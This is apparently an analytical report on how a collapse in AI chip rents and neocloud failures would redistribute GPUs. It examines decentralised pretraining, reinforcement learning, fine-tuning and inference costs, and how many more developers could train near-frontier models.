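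Nvidia's guarantees would be weakest in a glut, when neoclouds need them most, because a glut would also cut Nvidia's sales. Lenders briefly had reason to doubt Nvidia's backing in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive over an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of spying for China. Joe Kaiser, an investor in AI infrastructure, told Gioino that lenders might no longer value that backing as they had a week earlier. Kress, who ran the company in Huang's absence, promised to be "disciplined and selective" in supporting neoclouds. Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned, and shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and Iren each rose at least 20% that day, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*. Guarantees already signed bind Nvidia whoever runs it, but management can decline to issue new ones.

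### Which chips would scatter

Chips that are not part of a working cluster would spread most easily, because removing them destroys nothing. An unfinished site may have servers on order, in crates or in a warehouse, and if the project fails, the manufacturer or a lender can sell them to anyone who has a data hall with power. CoreWeave owed $6.9 billion in vendor financing, which is credit tied to equipment purchases, in September 2026. A supplier that took servers back would already have the sales staff to find new buyers. Large clouds would buy most of these servers in a shortage, but in a glut they would have spare chips of their own, and dealers would have to look for smaller customers.

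Older chips and small lots also tend to go to many different buyers. A hyperscaler has little use for 64 H100s in someone else's building, since checking and moving them would take nearly as much work as a much larger purchase. A university department, a start-up or a regional cloud company might want them. The eight-chip, air-cooled H100 server suits these buyers best, and it would probably be the most common item for sale in a liquidation.

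Lenders in a hurry would add to this supply. A fund that needs its money back by the end of the quarter may sell the chips to a dealer now for less than a patient owner could earn from them over three years. A bank that has lent only $5 million against a few hundred chips won't want to hire engineers to run them. Large lenders such as Blackstone can wait, so hurried sales would mostly involve small loans.

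### Ownership and access

Concentrated ownership can still allow wide access. Suppose one cloud company buys 10,000 H100s from a bankrupt neocloud and rents out 30% of them by the hour at $1.00. It would sell about 26 million GPU-hours a year, enough for 2,600 customers spending $10,000 each. The same chips would serve 100 organisations if each bought 100 for its own use, and only one if an AI developer bought them all to train its own models.

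Whether a large owner rents out its chips depends mostly on whether it has other uses for them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can give spare chips to their own researchers. An investment fund that has seized a cluster has no models to train and must find tenants, so a takeover by lenders might widen access more than a sale to a big technology company. The fund would probably rent to a few large tenants, as SpaceX does, because it would need sales and support staff to serve thousands of small ones.

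Small users paid high prices for access during the 2026 shortage. CoreWeave charged more than $40 million a year per megawatt on short contracts and $20 million to $25 million on contracts of four or five years, according to Cape Fear Advisors. About 98% of its revenue came from customers who had committed to pay whether or not they used the chips, which left little capacity for anyone who wanted a few hundred GPU-hours. A glut would probably narrow the price gap between short and long contracts.

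The chip owners most in need of revenue would probably be the least selective about their customers. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, said he had spoken to leading neoclouds that didn't understand how to keep one customer's data separate from another's, and that he had found only one secure enough to consider. If careful corporate customers avoid the weaker neoclouds, those neoclouds must rent their chips to customers who ask fewer questions about security and may be vetted less themselves.

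| Asset | Likely buyer or controller | Likely effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| Large working cluster with a strong customer contract | The lenders, through the borrowing company; perhaps the customer itself | Almost none while the contract lasts |
| Large working cluster without a customer | A hyperscaler, a surviving neocloud, or lenders with a hired operator | Wide if the owner rents by the hour; none if it trains its own models |
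| Racks of 72 liquid-cooled chips | Clouds with suitable halls | Through rental only |
| Servers for an unfinished site | Large clouds in a shortage; dealers and smaller clouds in a glut | Some new owners, and lower rents where the chips go into use |
| Old or small lots of eight-chip servers | Dealers, universities, start-ups and regional clouds, some of them abroad | Many new owners with little capacity each |
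| Idle chips that Nvidia has agreed to rent | Nvidia | Depends on whether Nvidia rents them out again |
| Building or land with a grid connection | Hyperscalers, AI developers and infrastructure funds | None until the new owner installs chips |

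## What scattered cheap chips can do: pretraining, fine-tuning and inference

A university or small cloud company that buys a few H100 servers from a liquidator can run almost any open-weight model and fine-tune many of them, but it can't pretrain a leading model on those servers. It could join them to other people's servers over the internet, as developers have done to train a model with 72 billion parameters. The largest such runs still use about a thousandth of the computation used to train a leading model.

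### How chips share a pretraining job

Pretraining repeats the same step hundreds of thousands of times. In the simplest arrangement, groups of chips hold identical copies of the model. Each group processes its own batch of text and calculates a gradient, a list of small corrections, one for every parameter. The groups then average their gradients and apply the result to every copy, so no group can begin the next step until the slowest has finished.

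A model with 100 billion parameters has a gradient of 200 GB, or 1,600 gigabits, if each number takes 16 bits. Sending it once over a 1 Gbit/s link takes 1,600 seconds, or nearly 27 minutes. A real exchange takes longer because each group also has to receive the average. A server in an H100 cluster typically has eight 400 Gbit/s links and can send the same gradient in half a second. Since the calculations in a step take seconds, chips on the slow link would sit idle almost all the time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that if a 671-billion-parameter model were trained over home connections with upload speeds of 60 Mbit/s, each exchange would take eight days and the whole run 5,000 years.

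Large models also don't fit on one chip, so developers must divide each copy among several. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, explain how engineers divide a model to suit the speed of the connections between chips. Splitting the calculations within a layer creates the most traffic, so engineers keep that inside a server, where chips exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second. Splitting the model into successive groups of layers creates less traffic, which the network between servers can carry at tens of gigabytes per second. An internet connection carries perhaps a hundredth or a thousandth of that.

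### Synchronising less often

The main way around the problem is to let each site train alone for a while. *DiLoCo*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Douillard, Feng and colleagues, set out the method that most later work builds on.

1. Every worker, which can be one server or a whole cluster, starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each worker trains its copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps without contacting the others.
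3. It then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The differences record how far its copy has moved, and in which direction.
4. The workers average their differences and use the average to update the shared model. The update also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, which worked much better than plain averaging.
5. Every worker downloads the updated model and starts again.

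If the workers synchronise every 100 steps, the 1,600 seconds in the example average 16 seconds per step. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts that to 4 seconds. This is tolerable because a single server training a large model may need 20 seconds or more per step.

Douillard and colleagues tested the method with eight workers, 500 steps between exchanges and a small model of 150 million parameters. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 15.02. Ordinary training using the same amount of computing scored 15.30 with larger batches and 14.72 with eight times as many steps, which took eight times as long. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%. These runs started from a partly trained model. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) reports runs that started from scratch, in which the method matched ordinary large-batch training only at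 the end, after 88,000 steps. Adding workers didn't speed up the early stages as it does in a data centre.

Later versions reduce the amount of data the workers send. They can round each number to a few bits, or send only the largest changes and leave the rest for later rounds. They can also send the model in pieces while training continues, so chips don't wait for a transfer to finish.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Google researchers, describes a method that removes most of the remaining waiting. A central program collects updates from whichever workers are ready, without waiting for the others. With eight workers, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 for standard training. In a test that mixed two generations of Google's AI chips, the slowest workers trailed the fastest by 18%, but the model matched the quality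 of one from a run that waited for every worker. In another test, the researchers quadrupled the number of workers for half of the job. Training time fell to 62% of the original, almost exactly the lowest possible with the extra chips, while standard training fell only to 80%. These abilities suit stranded chips, which would be of mixed ages and might be available only until a paying customer appeared. However, the largest models in these tests had 9 billion parameters, and each worker was a group of well-connected chips.

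Spreading a training run across more workers takes more computing to reach the same quality. Epoch AI calculates from results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one worker to eight does as much harm as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If the harm keeps growing at that rate, 20 workers would need about 1.8 times the computing of a centralised run, and 10,000 workers about 6 times. The Google results are more favourable, and the extrapolation to 10,000 is only a guess. *SPICE* (2026), a method published in November, reduces the loss of quality as the number of copies grows by having each worker send fewer numbers to more of the others.

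### The largest runs over the internet

A training run's size in FLOP is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens of training text. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count. The table uses this formula for every run except Grok 4, for which it uses Epoch AI's comparison.

| Run | Connection | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Reported efficiency |
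|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Computing 82% of the time |
| Consilience (2025) | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | Internet, mostly consumer GPUs | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | 63% of a centralised H100 run |
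| Marin (autumn 2026) | Donated GPUs | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion planned | 2.5 × 10^24 | |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Data centre | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 4 × 10^25 | 38 to 43% of the chips' rated speed |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Data centre | | | About 6 × 10^26 | |

Efficiency figures can measure the share of time a chip computes or the share of its rated speed it reaches. A chip that computes 94.5% of the time may still run at well under half its rated speed, as Llama 3's chips did according to *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025).

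INTELLECT-1 was the first 10-billion-parameter model trained jointly by contributors around the world, according to the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024). At its peak, the training run used 112 H100s in 14 servers, which alternated between 38 minutes of training and about 8 minutes of synchronising. Epoch AI rates the model as capable as a 1.5-billion-parameter model that a Chinese company trained with a similar amount of computing.

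*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the internet runs in the table. Anyone could join, but each participant was expected to bring at least eight B200s, which would cost about $600,000 at the prices Cao and colleagues found. On average, 17 participants contributed to each round. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for a similarly sized version of Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. The new model did worse than Llama 2 on several common-sense tests. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so the run caught up with an openly available model that was nearly three years old.

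The run's efficiency depends on heavy compression. Out of every 4,096 numbers, a participant sends the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. An update for the whole model is about 2 GB, 146 times smaller than if every number were sent at 32 bits. Participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, over links capped at 500 Mb/s down and 110 Mb/s up.

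Those numbers seem inconsistent. Each participant downloads the updates of up to 19 others, or about 37 GB. At 500 megabits per second this takes 10 minutes, and with the upload the chips would be computing only about 62% of the time. If the limits were in mega*bytes* per second, eight times faster, the exchange would take roughly as long as reported. The participants may also have overlapped some of the transfer with training. If the limits were in megabytes, Covenant-72B needed links of about 4 Gbit/s, which a commercial data hall can supply but most homes can't.

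Covenant-72B's method also requires every participant to hold the whole model, which rules out ordinary graphics cards. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), which assumes one GPU per worker and links of 50 Mbit/s to 1 Gbit/s, reports training a model of only 1.5 billion parameters and names memory as the constraint. Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research avoid this constraint by splitting the model into seven stages, so that each participant holds one. Participants must then pass intermediate results to the next stage for every small batch, and the researchers compress this traffic about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, 330 contributors trained Pluralis-8B, mostly on consumer GPUs, and the run kept its speed through 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Pluralis required a connection of at least 200 Mbit/s. It also ran some of the machines itself, along with the server that decided who could join.

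Larger models are easier to divide among chips, because widening each layer increases the calculations faster than the traffic between chips. Long documents can also be split. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) divided sequences of 132,000 tokens among eight A100s connected by 300 Mbit/s links. Compression made training almost as fast as on a fast network, whereas without it training ran more than 20 times slower. The result is promising, but the model had only 800 million parameters, so the job was much smaller than the ones that matter here.

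*DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pretraining a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over a 1 Gbit/s network. 0G Labs (2026), the blockchain company involved, cited this result to dispute that Covenant was the largest such run. But a model's parameter count doesn't show how much training it has had. The company announced a public retraining in March 2026 and promised to release the weights, which would let others check the claim.

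### How far scattered pretraining could grow

Epoch AI thinks that pretraining over the internet at frontier scale is technically feasible, but that developers are unlikely to gather enough chips for it this decade. The largest active network it found, which was training Covenant-72B, worked about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre could. Epoch uses two precedents to estimate an upper limit, and concludes that such networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, enough for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which would match the generation of GPT-4 and Llama 3. Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

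It also estimates that the computing used in decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against 5-fold for frontier runs. If both rates held, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. Recent growth has been slower, though. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 did some 15 months earlier, or roughly fivefold a year, so the gap to the frontier stayed about the same.

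A glut would remove part of the obstacle Epoch identifies, since idle chips would be easier to collect. But it would also make connected clusters cheaper, and they are better for training. Suppose a good cluster rents for $1.00 per GPU-hour. If splitting a run among 20 sites takes 1.8 times the computing, scattered chips are worth renting only below about $0.56, which isn't far above the running-cost floor. If the loss were as small as Google's tests suggest, scattered chips would be competitive at nearly $1.00. The blocks of fewer than 5,000 GPUs that Musk said were getting cheaper are large by the standards of internet training. A bankrupt neocloud's 1,000 connected H100s, running at 40% of their rated speed, would perform 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, over six times as much as went into Covenant-72B.

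The foundation of Jensen Huang and his wife donated the GPU time for the run in the table by Marin, an open research project, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The run is about five times the size of Covenant-72B, and pretraining was due to finish on 1 December 2026.

Large companies have a different reason to split training, which is to draw power from several places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats such runs separately from those that volunteers and small firms organise. Google DeepMind (2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, though Epoch expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. A company that bought several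 failed neoclouds could use the same technique to train one model across all their data halls without moving servers.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a pretrained model's reasoning, is easier to divide among scattered chips. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Only the adjustment needs chips that communicate constantly. Any machine that can run the model can produce attempts, and it sends back only text.

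Suppose the model has 32 billion parameters. Each new version is 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which takes about 9 minutes to download over a 1 Gbit/s link. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is well under a megabyte, so uploading it takes almost no time. The chips can keep generating attempts while the next version downloads, because training still works if the attempts come from a version of the model that is 2 to 5 updates old.

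The company Prime Intellect used this approach for *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which started from an existing open-weight model of 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines generated attempts. They used four times as much computing as the machines that updated the model, partly because the developers discarded any group of attempts in which none did better than the rest. So about 80% of the computing could be scattered.

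Older chips suit the part of the work that can be scattered, which is generating attempts. Generating text depends mainly on how fast a chip reads its memory, while updating the model depends on how fast it does arithmetic. The larger-memory A100 has about 60% of an H100's memory speed but only a third of its arithmetic speed, so it is less far behind when generating attempts.

Epoch AI still listed INTELLECT-2 as the largest decentralised run of this kind at the end of 2025. Prime Intellect had already built the system for training on scattered chips, but it trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster. This suggests that the savings weren't yet worth the trouble. Cheaper scattered chips would strengthen the case for decentralised training.

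### Fine-tuning and distillation

Most fine-tuning needs no link to the outside. Memory is the first limit on what one server can do. Adjusting every parameter of a model can take 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips store the parameter, its gradient and two running averages, each at 32 bits. A 32-billion-parameter model takes 512 GB, which fits in the 640 GB of an eight-H100 server. A 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1,150 GB and needs two servers. Developers often reduce the memory needed by freezing the model and training a small set of added parameters, a method known as LoRA. The frozen 72-billion-parameter model takes only 144 GB, which leaves plenty of room on one server.

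Computing time is rarely the obstacle to fine-tuning. Suppose a company fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, making three passes over the data. By the formula above, this takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 9 GPU-hours on H100s at 40% of their rated speed. That costs $22 at $2.50 per GPU-hour and $9 at $1.00, a difference too small to affect the company's plans.

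Cheap chips make more difference to a large job. Lidin and colleagues turned Covenant-72B into a chat model by fine-tuning it on 14.8 billion tokens, a stage they ran outside the network of contributors. By the same formula, this fine-tuning would take about 4,400 GPU-hours, or 12 days on two H100 servers. It would cost $11,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour, $4,400 at $1.00 and $1,800 at $0.40. At the lower prices, an academic group that could afford only one version before might try several.

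Distillation trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The developer collects a large set of questions, has the larger model answer them, removes the bad answers and fine-tunes the small model on the rest. If the set contains a million answers of 2,000 tokens, training an 8-billion-parameter model on it once takes about 67 GPU-hours. Generating those 2 billion tokens takes far more, but any number of separate servers can share that work. Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 project generated training data this way on scattered machines. If the larger model is closed, the cost of the answers depends on its owner's price per token, not the price of chips.

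### Running a trillion-parameter model on one server

Inference on a large open-weight model also fits within one server, though only just. A trillion parameters take 2,000 GB at 16 bits each and 500 GB at 4 bits. Rounding to 4 bits usually reduces accuracy slightly. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 GB of memory, so the 4-bit version leaves 140 GB for working data, mainly a processed record of each conversation. Each server runs the model on its own, so scattering the servers doesn't slow them down.

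The server's speed depends on how fast it reads its memory. Each pass adds one token to every conversation in progress, and if there are many, the server has to read nearly all 500 GB. The eight chips can together read about 27 TB per second, so a pass takes at least 19 milliseconds, which allows at most about 50 passes a second. If the software achieves half of that with 80 conversations running at once, each user gets 25 tokens per second, faster than most people read, and the server produces 2,000 tokens per second, or 7.2 million an hour. This is an estimate from the hardware's limits. A real server could easily do half or twice as well, depending mostly on the software and the length of the conversations.

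| Share of the server's capacity in use | Cost per million tokens at $2.50 | At $1.00 | At $0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.78 | $1.11 | $0.44 |
| 25% | $11.11 | $4.44 | $1.78 |
| 5% | $55.56 | $22.22 | $8.89 |

The cost per token depends more on how busy the server is than on the rent. A company with enough customers to keep a server busy pays $2.78 per million tokens even during a shortage, while a small office that uses one 5% of the time pays $22.22 even in a glut. Most users would therefore benefit from cheap chips by buying tokens from a busy host. Renting a whole server makes sense for users who have a steady supply of work or a reason to keep their prompts private.

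Bulk jobs can fill a server without any customers. The 2 billion tokens in the distillation example would keep one busy for about 12 days and cost $5,600 during a shortage or $2,200 in a glut.

People with smaller chips can split the model among themselves, but generating each token then takes longer. A 500 GB model needs at least 21 consumer cards with 24 GB of memory each. If each card passes its results to the next over the internet, with a 40-millisecond delay per hop, each token takes more than 0.8 seconds. That is too slow for conversation but acceptable for producing data overnight, since the cards can work on many texts at once.

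### Which uses gain most

The ranking below combines how well each activity can run on scattered chips with how much chip prices had limited it. Fine-tuning needs at most a server or two, but it ranks fourth because most of it was already cheap.

| Rank | Activity | Smallest useful unit | Cost of scattering | What a glut would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bulk generation of text, including answers for distillation | One server, or a chain of consumer cards | Almost none | Much: GPU-hours are most of the cost |
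| 2 | Hosting open-weight models for users | One server for a trillion parameters | Little, if each server is busy | Much for busy hosts, and for their customers |
| 3 | Reinforcement learning | One server per generator, plus a connected cluster for updates | Little for about 80% of the computing | Much, but someone must still supply the cluster |
| 4 | Fine-tuning | Part of a server, up to two servers | None when the job fits | Little for small jobs, more for billions of tokens |
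| 5 | Pretraining of up to about 10^24 FLOP | An eight-chip server per participant, or a consumer GPU if the model is split | Slower chips, and perhaps 1.8 times the computing with 20 participants | Some, though a connected cluster of 1,000 chips would usually be better |
| 6 | Pretraining a frontier model | Tens of thousands of connected chips | The largest internet runs are about 1,000 times too small | Almost nothing for owners of scattered chips |

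Pretraining could rank higher among the uses of scattered chips if methods such as SPICE and Decoupled DiLoCo kept their quality with 100 billion parameters and hundreds of participants. Nobody has yet shown this publicly, and testing it would require a large pool of chips for several months.

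## How many more developers could train near-frontier models

If H100 rents fell from $2.50 to $1.00 an hour, perhaps one to six more developers could train a near-frontier model, meaning one at most about a year behind the best model at the time. About a dozen developers had trained models on the largest scale by mid-2025. The increase would be small because the final training run is only part of a developer's costs, and because a bust would also leave many of the developers who could use cheap chips with less money.

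### What a training run costs to rent

The rent for a training run depends on the size of the run, the speed of the chips and the hourly price:

rental cost = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation here means the share of its rated speed that a chip reaches. At about 40% utilisation, as in the Llama 3 run, an H100 delivers about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour.

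Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, is a recent near-frontier model with open weights. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which comes to 4.1 million H100-hours. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, it scored slightly higher than OpenAI's o3, released nine months earlier. The table compares it with two smaller open models and with GPT-5, for which Epoch's estimate is speculative. *UberWeb* (2026) gives the figure for Trinity Large, and *EngGPT2* (2026), a report by that model's own developers, gives the figure for EngGPT2.

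| Model | Training FLOP | H100-hours at 40% utilisation | Rent at $2.50 | At $1.00 | At $0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 | 5.7 × 10^22 | 40,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 | $16,000 |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10^24 | 0.9 million | $2.3 million | $0.9 million | $0.4 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 4.1 million | $10 million | $4.1 million | $1.6 million |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 46 million | $116 million | $46 million | $19 million |

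Real bills can be much higher. EngGPT2's developers used about 250,000 GPU-hours, mostly on A100s, and put the cost at €500,000, around five times what the formula gives for H100s. An A100 can do about a third as much arithmetic per hour as an H100, and theirs ran at only about 20% of rated speed. A team with little experience of large runs should probably expect closer to 20% than 40%.

### Costs that cheap chips don't reduce

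*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29 to 49% of the total, hardware 47 to 64% and electricity 2 to 6%. These figures leave out the cost of buying data.

The hardware share covers much more than the final run, because developers test ideas on small models first and some large runs fail. Cottier and colleagues estimate that all this work together takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run. One small project falls within that range. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that producing a synthetic training corpus took 16,044 H100-hours, of which 6,145 went into the final version. The ratio has probably risen for companies near the frontier. Epoch AI's *Keeping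 up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that most of the computing AI companies pay for goes to experiments, and that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model the size of Kimi K2.5 and uses 2.2 times as much computing in total as the final run needs, near the middle of Cottier's range. At a rent of $2.50, computing costs $22 million. If staff make up 40% of the total cost, they add $15 million, for a total of $37 million. At $1.00, computing falls to $9 million and the total to $24 million, so a 60% cut in rent reduces the total by 36%. At $0.40, an 84% cut, the total is about $18.5 million, half the original.

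Staff might also become cheaper in a bust. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. For a year, $15 million would therefore employ about 43 people at the American companies' rate, or 100 at the middle of DeepSeek's range. Doctorow expects a crash to put many engineers out of work, but surviving companies would try hardest to hire the few who have managed a large training run.

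The developer also needs enough connected chips at the same time. Training Kimi K2.5 in 90 days would take about 1,900 H100s on one fast network. During the 2026 shortage, a developer might have had to sign a one-year contract to get them. That would cost about $42 million, four times the rent for 90 days, though the chips would be useful for experiments in the other nine months. Buying is even harder. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million, although the training run used up only about $40 million of its value. For a newcomer, short rentals of large clusters might matter as much as a lower hourly price, and a glut would probably bring both.

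### From a lower price to a number of developers

A developer with $4 million for a final training run can buy 1.6 million GPU-hours at $2.50 each, 4 million at $1.00, or 10 million at $0.40. If the price falls from $2.50 to $1.00, developers whose budgets were up to 2.5 times too small for a given run can afford it. If it falls to $0.40, so can those whose budgets were up to 6.25 times too small. The number of such developers depends on how budgets are distributed.

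Budgets are mostly secret, but the sizes of finished models give a rough idea of them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects the world's supply of computing for AI, assumes that 40% of it will go to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and divides that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in earlier years. In 2023, about 90% of training computing went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and just under 9% to models ten to a hundred times smaller. Since each model in the second group uses about a tenth as much computing, the two groups contain about the same number of models.

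The median forecast for 2026 is 7 new models within a factor of about three of the largest run's compute, 15 within a factor of ten and 22 within a factor of about thirty. That is roughly 15 models for each factor of ten in compute, so a price cut should add about 15 × log10(old price ÷ new price) models a year.

In this formula, rent is the only obstacle. If 40% of costs stay fixed, as in the example above, the cost of a whole project falls by only 36% or 50%, and fewer additional developers can afford one.

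| H100 price | Size of run for the same rent | Extra models a year if rent is the only obstacle | Extra models a year if 40% of costs stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 2.5 times larger | 6 | 3 |
| $0.40 | 6.25 times larger | 12 | 5 |

Some of the extra models would come from companies that already train several. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They came from 12 developers; OpenAI made eight and Google six. At that ratio, there would be one new developer for every two or three extra models. If every extra model came from a newcomer, there would be as many new developers as models. Across these two cases, the table implies one to six new developers at $1.00 and two to twelve at $0.40.

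These numbers could be too low. At the top of Kumar and Manning's 90% range, models are more than twice as densely packed just below the frontier, which would more than double the estimate. Their database also misses some smaller models.

A stronger reason to think the estimate is too high is that $10 million is not much money for a large company. In Epoch AI's table from May 2026, the open models of five developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, OpenAI and Z.ai, the new name of Zhipu AI) each took between 4 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Many other companies could have rented the chips for a run of that size at 2026 prices. Most didn't, presumably because they lacked the staff, the experience or a reason to want their own model, and cheaper chips would change none of these.

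### How the forecasts have held up

The estimate relies on Kumar and Manning's forecast, whose median for the end of 2025 was 45 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% range of 32 to 64. They cite an Epoch count of 24 at the end of 2024, and Epoch counted 33 by mid-2025. At that pace, the count would have reached 42 by the end of the year, close to the forecast's median.

The forecast for larger models looks too high. The median was 7 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025 and 24 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a similar figure, about 30 by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 in its low and high scenarios. But Epoch's mid-2025 list has only two models clearly above that threshold, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Grok 4 followed in July 2025. Epoch estimates that GPT-5,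 released that August, took about a seventh as much computing as Grok 3.

Nobody outside the companies can check the forecast for 2026. Epoch's May 2026 table has no training figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the largest runs have grown more slowly than expected, the same money will bring a newcomer closer to the frontier than the forecast implies. But the count of additional developers would change little, because the method finds about as many models just below one threshold as just below another.

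### Would the leaders pull further ahead?

This section has so far assumed that frontier training runs stay the same size. But chips would get cheaper for everyone, and if OpenAI's runs also become 2.5 times larger, a developer who was ten times behind will still be ten times behind.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of improved compute efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget achieves higher performance, which benefits the largest spenders too.

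Performance can be written as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money invested in training, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. Because both improved, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

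As costs fall, the largest investor gains a new ability first, followed by companies with moderate budgets. Eventually individuals can afford it too, but by then the largest investor has moved on to something better. Dangerous abilities would spread in the same order, so Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the time before others gain them to prepare defences.

A glut would improve f_h because owners would cut their prices, even if chips got no better. The change would be sudden and might last only two to five years. The model also initially assumes that every actor's budget stays the same. Pilz and colleagues later relax this assumption because leading companies have increased their spending much faster than others, widening their lead. In a bust, some leaders would have to spend less.

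Suppose a leader spends $500 million on its largest run and a follower spends $10 million. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, they get 200 million and 4 million hours, a ratio of 50 to 1. The table shows what happens when the price falls to $1.00 and their budgets change.

| Change in budgets | Leader's GPU-hours | Follower's GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither changes | 500 million | 10 million | 50 |
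| Leader's falls by half | 250 million | 10 million | 25 |
| Leader's falls by 80% | 100 million | 10 million | 10 |
| Both fall by half | 250 million | 5 million | 50 |
| Leader's falls by half, follower's by 80% | 250 million | 2 million | 125 |

The leader's training run gets smaller only if its budget falls by a larger percentage than the price of computing power, here more than 60%. A bust can therefore weaken the performance effect without reversing it. It narrows the gap between leader and follower only if the leader loses a larger share of its budget than the follower does.

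That is most plausible for a leader that depends on investors and rented chips. OpenAI, for example, has long contracts with CoreWeave and gets no benefit from cheap chips until it stops paying the old prices. Google and Meta own many of their chips and earn most of their income from advertising, so a glut could leave more spare chips for their own researchers and strengthen the performance effect for them.

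Epoch's low scenario suggests what smaller budgets would do by themselves. It assumes that AI progress disappoints, companies finish the clusters they have begun, and investment then levels off. The largest cluster costs $30 billion in 2030, compared with $200 billion if the trend continues. Only one or two developers keep up that level of spending, and about 3 models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest, compared with 11 on trend. By 2030 there are 61 models above 10^26 FLOP, compared with 235 on trend. The scenario doesn't include a collapse in chip prices, but even if cheap chips raised the total by three-quarters, to about 107, it would be less than half the number on trend. More companies could afford a near-frontier model at any given moment, but the world would have fewer large models than if the boom had continued.

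How far followers could catch up also depends on what caused the bust. Pilz and colleagues note that the leaders' advantage shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling, since extra computing then gains them little while others catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more on them has gained little since. If investors gave up on AI because larger models had stopped being much more useful, followers with cheap chips would catch up quickly. The leaders would keep their advantage if companies had merely built too much and larger models were still better.

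### Who pays for open-weight models

Companies that can't afford to train their own models can use open-weight ones, so losing a single open developer could reduce access more than several new closed developers would increase it.

Cheap chips would help open developers only if they kept most of their income. In the example above, rents of $1.00 made the whole project 36% cheaper, so a developer that lost more than 36% of its funding could do less than before. At $0.40, it could lose half its funding and still do as much. After the dot-com crash, many young companies lost nearly all their funding.

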